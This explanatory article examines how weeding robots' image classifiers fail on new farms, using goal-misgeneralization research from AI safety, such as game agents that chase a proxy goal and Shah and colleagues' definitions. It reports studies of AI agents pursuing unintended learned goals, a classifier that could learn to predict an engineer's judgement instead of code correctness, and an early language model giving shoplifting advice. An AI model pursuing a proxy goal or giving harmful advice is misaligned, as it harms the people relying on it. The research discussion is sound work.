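# Telling capability failure from goal misgeneralization in agricultural robots

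## What happens between a weeding robot's camera and its nozzle?

A weeding robot photographs the ground as it moves, uses a learned image model to pick out the weeds, and treats each one with herbicide, a blade or a laser. According to *Towards practical object detection for weed spraying in precision agriculture* (2021), arable farmers usually spray the entire field with a selective herbicide, which kills weeds but spares the crop, and much of it lands on bare earth or crop plants. Treating only the weeds saves herbicide, but the result depends on the image model, and these models often do badly on a farm, in a season or at a growth stage that their training images did not cover. Some of these failures are *capability failures*, in which the robot cannot tell weeds from crops in the new conditions. Others may be *goal misgeneralization*, a term from AI safety research for a system that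 keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal. Because of how these robots work, both can leave the same weeds standing.

### From image to treatment

Three machines on sale in 2026 treat plants in different ways. See & Spray, from John Deere, is a boom sprayer with cameras and individually controlled nozzles. The company's product page, *See & Spray*, lists ten crops, including corn, soybeans, cotton and sugar beets. In wheat and barley it covers only broadleaf weeds, probably because grass weeds are hard to distinguish from crops that are also grasses. The ARA, from the Swiss company Ecorobotix, is a slower tractor-mounted sprayer used mainly in vegetables such as onions and carrots. *Ecorobotix's ARA Sprayer*, a 2025 technical overview from Sprayers 101, lists 156 nozzles and a claimed accuracy of 6 by 6 centimetres. The LaserWeeder, from Carbon Robotics of Seattle,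 burns weeds in high-value crops such as onions, carrots and lettuce.

Suppose a sprayer approaches a pigweed seedling growing between two soybean plants. A camera photographs the seedling, and an onboard processor runs the image through a neural network. The Robot Report's *AI for agriculture*, an early account of See & Spray by its developers, describes the network as convolutional, meaning that it builds up its answer from small patches of the picture. The network returns a position, a label such as "weed", and a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how strongly the image fits the label. The machine then compares the score with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, it sprays a seedling that scores 0.7 but not one that scores 0.4. The label can be wrong even when the score is high, because the network computes both from the same features.

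The operator usually controls the threshold through a *sensitivity setting*, which determines how sure the machine must be before it treats a plant. Raising the sensitivity lowers this threshold. John Deere's system has five settings, according to *Commercial sprayer efficiency for application success on targeted weeds* (2025). Australia's Grains Research and Development Corporation advises in *Timing and sensitivity* (2025) that operators can raise the sensitivity to detect smaller weeds, but the sprayer will occasionally misfire.

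Once the machine has detected a weed, it has to hit it. Sprayers 101's *John Deere See & Spray Select* describes an earlier version, built for fields without a crop, in which calibration ties each camera pixel to a nozzle and the sprayer opens two nozzles if a weed sits between them. Timing also matters. John Deere (2025) gives a top speed of 15 miles per hour, or 6.7 metres per second, and GRDC warns that a nozzle open too briefly can miss weeds at high speed or in wind. According to a Carbon Robotics brochure, the LaserWeeder uses one set of cameras to identify the plants and a second set to find each weed's meristem, the growing point, before firing a 240-watt laser at it.

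A machine can recognise a weed correctly and still fail to kill it. Blade weeders miss some weeds by design. Their blades open around each crop plant and close behind it, so the soil around the plant stays undisturbed and weeds survive there. Richard Smith, a University of California farm adviser, reported in UC Weed Science's *Advances continue in automated weeders* (2022) that such machines routinely removed 50 to 70% of the weeds in the seed line. Blaming the image model for every surviving weed would therefore overstate its errors.

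### Training and labels

The network learns to label plants through *supervised training*. People mark the plants in a set of photographs, and the network predicts labels for the same photographs. An algorithm compares the two and adjusts the network's internal numbers to shrink the difference, many thousands of times over. *Towards Efficient and Intelligent Laser Weeding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how much labour this takes. Three agronomists drew boxes around the crop plants and weeds in 1,556 photographs from fields of maize, soybean and mungbean, then marked the point where each weed's stem stood, and redid the labels on which they disagreed. Each weed took about 135 seconds, which comes to more than 400 hours for the 11,151 weeds in the set.

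Training then reduces a single number, the *loss*. In the system that Liu and colleagues built it has three parts:

L = 0.2 L_class + 0.3 L_box + 0.5 L_stem

The first part of the formula grows when the network mislabels a plant, the second when it misplaces the box, and the third with the distance between the predicted stem and the real one. The formula doesn't measure how the network reaches its answer. If every weed in the photographs were smaller than every crop plant, a network that responded only to size could label the plants as accurately as one that responded to leaf shape. Liu and colleagues sowed their weeds at staggered intervals, so the weeds varied in growth stage, which should make size a less reliable guide. However, their crops were all seedlings photographed 30 days after sowing.

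The labels also determine what kind of output the model can give. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of YOLO-Based Weed Detection in Precision Agriculture* (Zdraveska, Spasev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three main forms. *Image classification* assigns one label to a whole picture, or to a plant already cropped from it. This tests whether a model can separate crop from weed but gives a sprayer no location to aim at. *Object detection* draws a labelled box around each plant. *Segmentation* marks the plant's pixels, which gives its outline, but the labels take more work to produce and the model can need more computing power. Many weeding systems use detection as a compromise. In all three, part of the model acts as a classifier, deciding between "crop" and "weed" or between one species and another.

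### Which plants count as weeds

A weed is a plant growing where the farmer does not want it, so a robot cannot always identify one from its image alone. Potatoes are a crop in a potato field, but those that sprout from last year's tubers in a carrot field are weeds. They are hard to remove without damaging the carrots, and Ecorobotix sells an algorithm specifically for them.

Developers deal with this in two main ways. Some list the species to be treated. The ARA has a mode that sprays only thistles, docks and common ragwort, and one of the seven image collections that Zdraveska and colleagues compared labels twelve named weeds of cotton fields. Others teach the model the crop and count every other green plant as a weed. The American firm Stout takes this approach with its Smart Cultivator, a blade weeder. According to the firm's sponsored article in Growing Produce, *Innovative New Smart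 Cultivator Knows Weeds from Crops*, Stout trained the machine on thousands of labelled crop images, and it treats anything else in the row as unwanted. *Machine Learning Interventions for Weed Detection using Multispectral Imagery* (2024), a systematic review, likewise found that studies most often grouped the weeds into one "assorted" category.

The two definitions of a weed lead to different errors. A machine that removes only listed species will leave an unlisted weed, however clearly its cameras capture it, because it is following its instructions exactly. A machine that removes everything except the crop will remove the unfamiliar weed, but it is liable to remove a crop plant that looks unusual, such as a damaged seedling or a new variety. People need to know which definition a machine was using before they can call its decision wrong.

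On some machines, the operator can change the target plants from the cab. In Precision Farming Dealer's *Large Plant Model Allows LaserWeeder Operators to Update Targets*, Carbon Robotics chief executive Paul Mikesell explains that a farmer who finds Palmer amaranth in a field can tap a photograph of it on a tablet, and the LaserWeeder will start killing the weed. The underlying model, launched in February 2026, learned from 150 million labelled plants, and the company says two or three pictures are enough to adapt it to a field.

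### Measuring accuracy

Two kinds of error matter in the field. An *escape* is a weed that the machine leaves untreated. A *false treatment* is a crop plant or a patch of bare soil that the machine treats as a weed. Researchers usually report these errors through *precision* and *recall*. Precision is the percentage of treated plants that are weeds, and recall is the percentage of weeds that are treated. Suppose a strip of field has 100 weeds and 400 crop plants, and the machine treats 81 of the weeds and 9 of the crop plants. Its precision is 81 out of 90, or 90%, and its recall is 81 out of 100, or 81%. The 19 untreated weeds are escapes, and the 9 treated crop plants are false treatments.

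If the operator now raises the sensitivity, which changes only the threshold and not the model, the machine might treat 120 plants, 94 of them weeds. Recall goes up to 94% and precision drops to 78%.

Precision also depends on how weedy the field is. Suppose the machine, at its first setting, is moved to a cleaner field with 10 weeds among 400 crop plants. It treats 8 of the weeds and, as before, 9 crop plants. Precision is now 8 out of 17, or 47%, although the classifier handles each kind of plant about as well as before. Low precision on a new farm is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that the classifier has got worse.

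For models that draw boxes, the standard test of whether a predicted box is close enough to the true one is *intersection over union*, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 10 centimetres square and one is shifted 3 centimetres sideways, they share 70 square centimetres out of 130, a ratio of 0.54. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) gives 0.5 as the typical threshold, so this prediction would count as correct. If the shift were 5 centimetres, the ratio would fall to 0.33 and the prediction would count as an error.

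*Average precision* measures a model's performance across all score thresholds, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose one. It is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall, and a perfect model scores 1. *Mean average precision*, or mAP, is the mean of the average precisions for all the classes, such as twelve weed species. mAP50 uses a pass mark of 0.5 for box overlap, while mAP50:95 averages over pass marks from 0.5 to 0.95, which tests the position of the boxes much more strictly.

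Most of the research literature reports mean average precision (mAP), which is an imperfect guide to field performance because it summarises results across all confidence thresholds, while a sprayer runs at only one. It also does not measure aiming accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that the centre of a well-placed box could be far from the weed's stem. In their simulated weeding test, firing at the box centre eradicated 75% of the weeds, while firing at a separately predicted stem position eradicated 80% with about a third fewer shots. *Towards practical object detection for weed spraying in precision agriculture* argues for adding measures such as the area sprayed and the speed of the model. These measures also cover only results, so they do not show which property of the image led the classifier to its decision.

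### What an error costs

The harm from a false treatment depends on the tool. If a sprayer hits a soybean plant with a selective herbicide by mistake, the soybean normally survives, and the farmer has wasted a little chemical. Selective herbicides can still harm a crop, however, and some stunted the spinach in vegetable trials summarised by Rutgers (2026). A non-selective herbicide harms any green plant it lands on. For use with these herbicides, the ARA has a safety buffer around crop leaves, adjustable up to 16 centimetres, where it will not spray weeds. As Sprayers 101 notes, weeds close to the crop therefore escape.

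A crop plant is usually lost if a blade cuts through its stem or a laser burns its growing point. Liu and colleagues call laser damage to crops irreversible and therefore ask for a low rate of false positives. Their model mistook no crop plants for weeds, though its test images came from the same three fields as its training images. In the Rutgers trials, the laser reduced weed biomass by more than 97% and injured about 1% of the crop in peas and 2 to 3% in spinach and beets. Those injury figures do not distinguish crop plants mistaken for weeds from crop plants hit because of poor aim.

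A missed weed does less immediate harm than a false positive but may do more later, because it competes with the crop and sets seed. One Palmer amaranth plant can produce hundreds of thousands of seeds. A grower using a selective herbicide can therefore set a high sensitivity, whereas one using a laser has reason to accept more missed weeds. The same model's faults will show up mostly as wasted spray on the first farm and mostly as surviving weeds on the second.

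### The same errors from two causes

When a weeding robot moves to a new farm, the soil, light, camera angle, crop variety, weed species and growth stage in its images can all change. This is an example of *distribution shift*, which is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The field that supplied the training images is the *source field*, and the new one is the *target field*. In *On the Transferability of Agricultural Weed Detection Under Cross-Field Distribution Shift*, Prabhakar, Tenali and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to the cost of labels, because drawing the boxes takes expert knowledge. The resulting collections often cover one location, one growth stage or one weed species. The usual accuracy test does little to expose this weakness because its test images come from the same collection as the training images. For example,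 when a collection had no ready-made test set, Zdraveska and colleagues followed common practice and set aside a random 15% of its images.

One of the ARA's settings shows how a shift could produce the wrong target. In an established crop, the operator can tell the machine to ignore species and spray only plants below a certain size. This works while the weeds are young, but Sprayers 101 points out that it misses any weed as large as the crop, and the operator accepts that limitation. A classifier could learn the same rule unprompted if the weeds in its source field were the small plants. Every label could be correct and its test scores excellent. Size would be its *cue*, the property of the image on which its decisions depend. On a farm where the weeds came up first, it would still judge size accurately, but it would spray the small crop plants and leave the large weeds.

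A second classifier might have learned leaf shape, as its developers hoped, but be unable to make out the leaves in the target field's dust and hard shadow. It too would miss weeds and spray crop plants. A farmer who counted these errors could not tell from the count whether the machine had been unable to distinguish the plants or had sorted them competently by the wrong cue.

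## What separates a capability failure from a wrong goal?

Definitions that separate a capability failure from goal misgeneralization come from research on *reinforcement learning*. In this form of training, a program called the *agent* acts in an environment and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a reward. Most of the experiments use simple video games, where a researcher can move one object and watch what the agent does. Weed classifiers learn from labelled photographs instead, so the definitions need some adapting.

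### Two ways to fail in a game

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a game in which the player starts at the left of a level and gets past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged enemies and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. The reward had been correct throughout training, but getting the coin and running right had required the same moves in the training levels.

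Langosco and colleagues' conference slides illustrate a capability failure with an agent whose view of the game they corrupted by changing the contrast. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports both a capability failure and a wrong goal in a single agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a three-dimensional world, and it had learned to do so by following a partner that took the correct route. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they left its view alone but gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it steered past the obstacles and followed that partner, collecting repeated penalties and scoring far worse than an agent moving at random.

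A new farm can bring either kind of change. Dust and hard shadows affect a weeding robot much as the altered contrast affected the game-playing agent. A field where the weeds came up before the crop is more like the moved coin, because the pictures are clear but a rule that used to work now produces errors.

### Agents and devices

According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent earns little reward in a new environment but still seems to pursue some objective there. To make "seems to pursue" precise, they used a distinction from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). A system can be described as a *device*, by listing which output follows each input, or as an *agent*, by naming what it optimises. Both descriptions assign a probability to what the system does, so an observer can compare them using behaviour alone.

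Let τ (tau) stand for a *trajectory*, the record of one run from start to finish. Langosco and colleagues define two quantities:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

The first formula, the *agent mixture* p_agt(τ), is a weighted sum over every objective R that the system might have, such as "reach the coin" or "run right". Each term is the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce the trajectory τ, weighted by η_agt(R), the probability of R before observing the system. The *device mixture* p_dev(τ) does the same for devices d, which are fixed rules for responding to each situation. A system shows goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its runs. The same probabilities also indicate which objective fits best, since the support for each R is proportional to p_agt(τ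 | R) · η_agt(R).

Langosco and colleagues calculated both mixtures for a small grid in which any open square could be the goal. One simulated policy (a rule for choosing moves) reliably walked to the square where the goal had been during training, even though the goal had moved. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that this policy was an agent. It gave a probability of 0.07 for another policy, which had memorised a single route and moved at random once its starting point changed.

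The calculation becomes intractable in larger environments, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that sensible starting probabilities for the objectives are hard to choose. For CoinRun, they relied on watching the agent. The comparison is manageable with simple counts of plants, as a later section shows.

### Finding out what the system is doing instead

We can know that a system is pursuing the wrong goal without knowing what that goal is. The CoinRun agent might have been trying to run to the right, or to reach the wall that the coin always lay beside. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent continued through the wall in all 114 cases where it got that far, which supports the first explanation. A system's *learned target* is the task that best describes what its decisions accomplish, whether or not anyone intended that task.

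Another of their experiments is closer to sorting plants, because it depended only on how objects looked. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent had learned to follow colour, and it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out those in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem. Whether that was a failure depends on what the designer intended, since either colour or shape could have been the goal in the training mazes.

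The follow-up work suggests caution about predicting which cue a system will learn. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. They measured skill by the number of steps an agent needed to reach any object, about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for a random one, and separately measured preference by which object it reached first. Most agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but when the line was green, many preferred the line. A digital image stores yellow as a mixture of red and green, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that each agent had learned, more or less by chance, to detect its goal through one of these colour channels. The agents differed only in their *random seed*, the number that determines a network's starting values and the order of its training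 levels.

By contrast, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape generally mattered more than colour in its mazes, so neither result can be assumed to hold for plants without a test. None of these experiments examined weed classifiers. If the random seed has the same effect on them, a company that retrains its model on the same photographs could get one that relies on a different cue but has the same test score.

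### A definition that fits a classifier

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization in a way that covers systems trained without rewards. They call a model *capable* of a task in some setting if a developer can tune it to do the task well there quickly, compared with training a model from scratch. They call its behaviour *consistent with a goal* if it already does the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the model is capable of the intended task in the new setting but does some other task well instead. Requiring the model to be capable of the intended task rules out a capability failure, and the definition of Langosco and colleagues lacks this requirement.

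In a toy example from Shah and colleagues, an assistant books flights by weighting three features: cost, number of stops and whether the flight is at night. The user dislikes all three, but the assistant learns weights that favour expensive night flights, because these weights fit the user's few past choices as well as the correct ones do. Changing the three weights counts as quick tuning, so the assistant is capable of finding the most expensive flight, but not the itinerary with the fewest daytime flights, which would need a feature it lacks. The corresponding test for a weed classifier is whether the network still extracts leaf shape from the target field's images, even if its decisions depend on something else.

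Adapted to a weed classifier, the definition becomes three conditions:

1. The classifier learned from correct labels and sorted the plants well in the source field, but it sorts them badly in the target field.
2. A handful of labelled images from the target field would be enough to make it sort the plants well there, many fewer than a new model would need.
3. Before any such tuning, its decisions in the target field already accomplish some other task almost perfectly, such as treating every plant below a certain height.

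If extra labels help the classifier no more than they would help an untrained network, the problem is a capability failure. The procedure in the second condition is called *few-label tuning*, and a later section covers the results of trying it. A classifier can also pass that test without having a wrong target. A new camera might make every image slightly darker and push all the scores below the threshold, so that the robot treats almost nothing. A few labels could correct this, but the classifier hasn't really mastered a task by treating almost nothing. A wrong target therefore requires both the second and third conditions. Neither has a sharp boundary, and Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional.

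Shah and colleagues apply the idea to image classifiers. In one example, other researchers had deliberately trained a classifier on photographs of huskies and wolves in which every wolf stood in snow. It then labelled any animal in snow as a wolf. In another, a system for diagnosing skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. They interpret the learned targets as "detect snow" and "detect rulers". They list detecting image features as the skill that survived, but they report no attempt to tune either classifier for its intended task, so the evidence for the second condition is weaker than for the third.

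### When training and use pull apart

A *proxy cue* is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but may not elsewhere. Plant size is a proxy cue if the weeds in the source field happened to be small. A *conflict case* is a plant for which the proxy cue and the intended cue give different answers, such as a weed that has outgrown the crop. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) describes the distribution shift that makes proxy cues dangerous, in which conflict cases make up a small share α of the training data and a larger share β of what the system meets in use. The risk of goal misgeneralization is greatest when α is close to 0, and the damage is greatest when β is close to 1.

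Suppose that conflict cases make up 1% of the plants in the source field and 80% of those in the target field. A classifier that sorts perfectly by size gets only the conflict cases wrong, so it scores 99% in the source field and 20% in the target field. Another classifier sorts by leaf shape and misclassifies 2% of the plants in each field, so it scores 98% in both. A developer who chose between them on source-field accuracy would choose the one that sorts by size.

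Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this for reinforcement learning. Because training never finds the perfect policy, they assume it stops at one whose average reward is within a small margin ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, the policies within that margin include one that pursues the proxy goal perfectly and fails at the true goal in use. The theorem shows that training could produce such a policy, but not how likely that is, which depends on the network's *inductive biases*, its built-in tendencies to learn some patterns more readily than others.

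The number of conflict cases needed to prevent the problem seems to vary. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels, the agents got much better at going for the coin, and more randomisation helped further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried a range of proportions in three grid games. In two of them, a maze with cheese usually in the corner and a hunt for keys and chests, agents trained in the standard way kept pursuing the proxy until conflict cases made up about 10% of the levels. In the third, a maze where the cheese usually sat on a dish, 1% was enough. We therefore can't use the 2% figure to work out how many outsized weeds a set of training photographs needs.

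The same experiments show how to check whether an agent is still competent. On the conflict levels, the failing agents earned little of the true reward but scored highly when the researchers counted visits to the proxy goal instead. An agent that could no longer find its way through the maze would have scored poorly on both measures.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a remedy in which agents keep training on the levels where they fall furthest short of the best achievable score. With 1% conflict levels, this kept agents pursuing the true goal in the corner maze, while standard training did not. For a weeding company, the nearest equivalent would be to collect more photographs of the plants its model gets most wrong, but someone must first photograph some of these plants and label them correctly.

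### Why good training results cannot settle it

If the source field contains no conflict cases, the classifier's behaviour there cannot show which cue it uses. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment *ambiguous* between two objectives if the best behaviour for one is also the best for the other under every condition that training covers. They then prove that a training method that may produce any fully capable agent may produce one that pursues the wrong objective elsewhere, even if all the feedback was correct. One of their examples is a classifier that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. If the labels are all correct, the classifier might learn to recognise correct code or to predict what the engineer would say. These would lead to different judgements only on code with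 faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

If every weed in the source field is smaller than every crop plant, a robot could sort them by size or by leaf shape. Ten thousand more photographs of that field would not resolve this ambiguity, because a robot using either cue could still score perfectly on them.

The proof applies only to training methods with no built-in preference between the two objectives. Real networks do have preferences, and a developer who understood them might predict the outcome. The proof also assumes agents that behave optimally, which no weed classifier does. A developer can still settle the question by testing the classifier on plants where the cues disagree or by examining the network's inner workings.

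### Can a classifier have a goal?

One objection is that a classifier has no goals. Langosco and colleagues say that the two failures are difficult to disentangle in supervised learning. In a game, capability roughly corresponds to understanding how the world works, and the goal to understanding what earns the reward, so an agent can be good at jumping over enemies but wrong about the coin's role in earning the reward. A classifier only turns an image into a label. In the terms of Orseau and colleagues, it looks like a device rather than an agent, and when it labels a large pigweed "soybean", it shows no separate behavior, like the game agent's jumping, that would prove its skills are intact.

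One reply is that the definition concerns only behaviour. Shah and colleagues do not require a model to represent its goal or want to reach it. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the practice of treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals to explain what it does. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) argues that this "as-if" agency is worth studying even in a thermostat, whether or not a thermostat is truly an agent. Its companion, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), points out that the stance is optional and that the same system can usually be interpreted as an agent in many ways. It even questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in principle. On this view, the description "the classifier's target is small plants" is worth keeping only if it helps people anticipate the classifier's errors.

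The robot's other skills don't show whether it has a capability failure or a wrong goal. A robot that sprays the wrong plants still follows the row, locates each plant and opens the right nozzle at the right moment, much as the agent in CoinRun still runs and dodges. But a robot whose classifier was guessing would also drive straight and hit what it aimed at. Intact driving and aiming show that the fault lies in the choice of plants, but which failure caused it depends on whether the classifier can still distinguish the plants in the target field.

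### Can any set of errors be called a goal?

The third condition may be too easy to satisfy, because every classifier is perfect at the task "treat exactly the plants that this classifier treats". Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a more general problem. They split behaviour into a *reward function*, which represents what someone wants, and a *planner*, which turns wants into actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that leads from one to the other. A perfectly rational robot that wanted to kill soybeans would spray the same plants as a robot that wanted to save them but always chose the worst action for that goal. Choosing the simplest explanation does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann find that some of the simplest combinations are absurd, such as a planner that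 ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour.

Shah and colleagues try to block the empty descriptions by requiring a *non-trivial* task on which the model does nearly as well as possible. They do not define "non-trivial", but a workable test is whether the description predicts new errors. "Treat whatever the classifier treats" predicts nothing about the next plant until the classifier has classified it. "Treat every plant under 10 centimetres" predicts that the robot will miss tall weeds, and a single field of them could refute it. The permeable wall in CoinRun was a test of this sort.

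Brown and Young ran a larger experiment. They trained 108 agents to find objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes, then let each agent choose between two objects at a time, in 276 pairings. The agents had never trained for these choices. Brown and Young described each agent with 24 scores, one for how strongly it favoured each object, and estimated the scores from three-quarters of the pairings. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairings, so they did more than redescribe the choices used to estimate them.

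Prediction does not fully answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. "The robot is after small plants" and "the robot is after weeds but gives too much weight to size" predict exactly the same errors, so no field trial could separate them. This would matter a great deal to someone trying to explain human preferences, the problem Armstrong and Mindermann address. It matters less for a weeding robot, because its developers know what they intended and would repair either fault in the same way.

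### When the instructions were wrong

Both definitions apply only when the training feedback was correct. If the labels, settings or instructions were wrong, the fault is a *specification error*. Shah and colleagues distinguish what the designers want, the specification they write, and what the system's behaviour accomplishes. A specification error is a mismatch between the first two, and goal misgeneralization is a mismatch between the last two. Langosco and colleagues offer a practical way to tell them apart when a system behaves badly, which is to check its score on the training objective. The score is still high if the objective was faulty, but low if the system has misgeneralized.

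To apply this to a weeding robot, someone could label the plants in the target field by the same rules that the original labellers followed. If the robot's decisions match these labels and the farmer is still unhappy, the rules are at fault. For instance, the labellers might have marked every potato plant as a crop, while the customer grows carrots and wants potato plants removed. Similarly, if the operator of an ARA sprayer has set it to treat weeds by size, the large weeds it leaves are the result of an instruction. A classifier that had learned the size rule by itself could open the same nozzles, and someone could tell the two cases apart only by checking the settings and labels.

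Without those records, the question may have no answer. Shah and colleagues leave undecided why InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model, gave detailed advice on shoplifting although its developers had trained it to be harmless as well as helpful. It might have learned to be informative even when that does harm, because this was never a problem in its training examples. But the people rating its answers had been told to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded answers of this kind.

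### Mixtures

A single robot can have several of these faults at once, and its learned goal can mix the intended goal with a wrong one. In one experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent had to collect apples and avoid monsters, and it could pick up shields for protection. It was trained in 25-step runs, where monsters were almost always present. In 200-step runs, it kept gathering shields after the monsters had gone, at the expense of apples, but less single-mindedly than if it had been pursuing only shields. A weed classifier might likewise give some weight to leaf shape but too much to size. It would then classify moderately large weeds correctly and very large ones incorrectly.

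The two failures can also be hard to separate in principle. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) studies agents that set their own intermediate targets and finds the division sensible as a description of behaviour. But it notes that judging whether a target is worth pursuing also takes capability, so a loss of capability can lead an agent to pursue the wrong target. In a weeding robot, for example, hard shadow might obscure the leaf edges, and the classifier would then sort plants by size because that was the only usable cue left.

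One way to measure a mixture is to ask how consistent the errors are. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put the same questions to language models at least 30 times and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

One approach divides a system's error into bias, which stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance, which changes. It associates bias with the steady pursuit of a wrong goal and variance with incoherence. For a weed classifier, the attempts could be photographs of the same plant from slightly different angles. But consistent errors alone would not show that the classifier had a wrong target. A classifier that could not tell dusty plants apart would make the same mistake each time if it labelled them all "crop".

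Sorting the errors by what explains them is more informative. Suppose a robot makes 100 errors in a new field. In 60 of them, it spared a large weed or sprayed a small crop plant. Another 25 involve plants in deep shadow, with no pattern to the mistakes, and the last 15 involve weeds of a species missing from its list. More photographs of large weeds and small crop plants might correct the 60, and a lamp or a hood over the camera might correct the 25. Correcting the last 15 only requires adding the species to the list.

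## How much accuracy is lost on new farms, in new seasons and at new growth stages?

A weed detector tested on images from a new location can lose anywhere from a few percentage points to three-quarters of its score. The largest losses come from tests in which the location, camera, weed species and labelling rules all change. When fewer things change, the loss is usually smaller and its cause is easier to identify.

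### Seven collections of weed photographs

Zdraveska and colleagues trained a detector on each of seven public image collections and tested each detector on all seven, giving 7 tests on the training collection and 42 on a different one. The collections include maize fields photographed from farm machinery, cotton fields photographed by hand, fallow land and gardens. Because each collection named its weeds differently, the researchers merged all weed species into a single class, "weed", and deleted the crop labels. The crop plants remained in the images, so if a detector drew a box around one, it counted as an error.

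The average mAP50:95 fell by about 75%, from 0.603 when the training and test images came from the same collection to 0.148 when they came from different collections.

Some pairs did far better than this average. The best transfer score, 0.562, came from a model trained on five weed species in fallow fields and tested on a collection devoted to Palmer amaranth. A model trained on cotton weeds scored 0.551 on the same test. Both scores are less than a quarter below the 0.723 achieved by a model trained on the Palmer amaranth images themselves. Both models' training collections include Palmer amaranth as a labelled species, which probably explains much of their success.

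Transfer was also asymmetric. A model trained on collection A and tested on B could score quite differently from one trained on B and tested on A. Zdraveska and colleagues attribute this to differences in variety, species, backgrounds and labelling style. Some of the asymmetry may also reflect how hard each collection is as a test. A model trained and tested on ACRE, a set of robot photographs of maize and bean fields, scored only 0.49, compared with 0.85 for one trained and tested on the cotton collection. But ACRE was also one of the least useful collections to train on, so its difficulty as a test explains only part of the asymmetry.

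The researchers then trained one model on the training images from all seven collections. It averaged 0.62 across the seven test sets, about the same as the separate models averaged on their own collections, although it scored only 0.32 on ACRE. This average does not measure transfer to new farms, because the model had trained on images from every collection in the test. It does show that one small network can learn all seven tasks, so network size does not explain the poor transfer. To find out whether varied training prepares a model for an unseen farm, the researchers would have to leave one collection out of training and test on it.

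### Differences in the labels

Part of the fall from 0.603 to 0.148 may come from differences in how boxes were drawn rather than from worse plant recognition. Suppose one collection's boxes cover a weed's full leaf spread, 10 centimetres square, while another's leave out the leaf tips and are 8 centimetres square. The smaller box covers 64% of the larger one, so their intersection over union is 0.64. That meets only the first three (0.50, 0.55 and 0.60) of the ten thresholds used in mAP50:95. A model that drew the smaller boxes, found every weed and made no false detections would score 1 on mAP50 but only 0.3 on mAP50:95 when tested against the larger ones. In the benchmark, a program drew ACRE's boxes as the tightest rectangle around each plant's outline, and people labelling other collections may have drawn theirs more loosely.

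The size and number of plants per image also vary. The maize collection has about 79 labelled plants per image, and the cotton collection has fewer than two. A model trained on cotton images, where weeds fill much of the frame, has to find dozens of small plants in each image when it is applied to maize.

The collections also differ in which weeds they label. If other weeds grow among the Palmer amaranth in the collection devoted to that species, a model that correctly detects them will have those detections counted as errors. The definition of a right answer has changed between training and testing, so the resulting drop in score is neither a capability failure nor goal misgeneralization.

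One of the seven collections, the photographs of fallow land, could have taught a model the wrong target. It contains weeds but no crop, so a model could do well on it by drawing a box around every green plant. In a maize field, the same model would also box the maize. The benchmark would count those boxes as errors, but its published scores do not separate boxes on crop plants from boxes on bare soil, so they cannot show whether this happened.

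### When a low score points to a wrong cue

A fall in accuracy is usually compatible with both capability failure and goal misgeneralization. An exception is when a classifier with only two possible answers scores well below what it would get by guessing. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of crop plants and weeds. A classifier that cannot tell them apart should get about 50% right. If it gets only 20% right, it must be telling them apart somehow, because reversing all its answers would make it 80% right. This is strong evidence of a misleading cue.

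We can't use mean average precision to tell whether a detector is guessing or consistently following a bad cue, because a detector that places boxes at random already scores close to 0. Classifiers present a similar problem when there are a dozen or more species to choose from, since one that guesses and one that consistently follows a bad cue can both score very low. For most of the published results, we have to look at which errors the models made and what reduced them.

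### The same crop in another field

Sugar beet gives a cleaner comparison than the seven collections, because the crop and the three pixel classes (soil, crop and weed) stay the same. In *Towards Domain Generalization in Crop and Weed Segmentation for Precision Farming Robots*, Weyler, Läbe and colleagues (2023) trained a network on drone images of one field in Bonn. They measured *mean intersection over union* (mIoU), which applies the overlap ratio used for boxes to the pixels of each class and averages the three results. The network scored 0.92 in Bonn, 0.47 in Zurich and 0.62 in Stuttgart. Networks trained on images from the new fields scored 0.88 in Zurich and 0.92 in Stuttgart, so those fields were not much harder in themselves.

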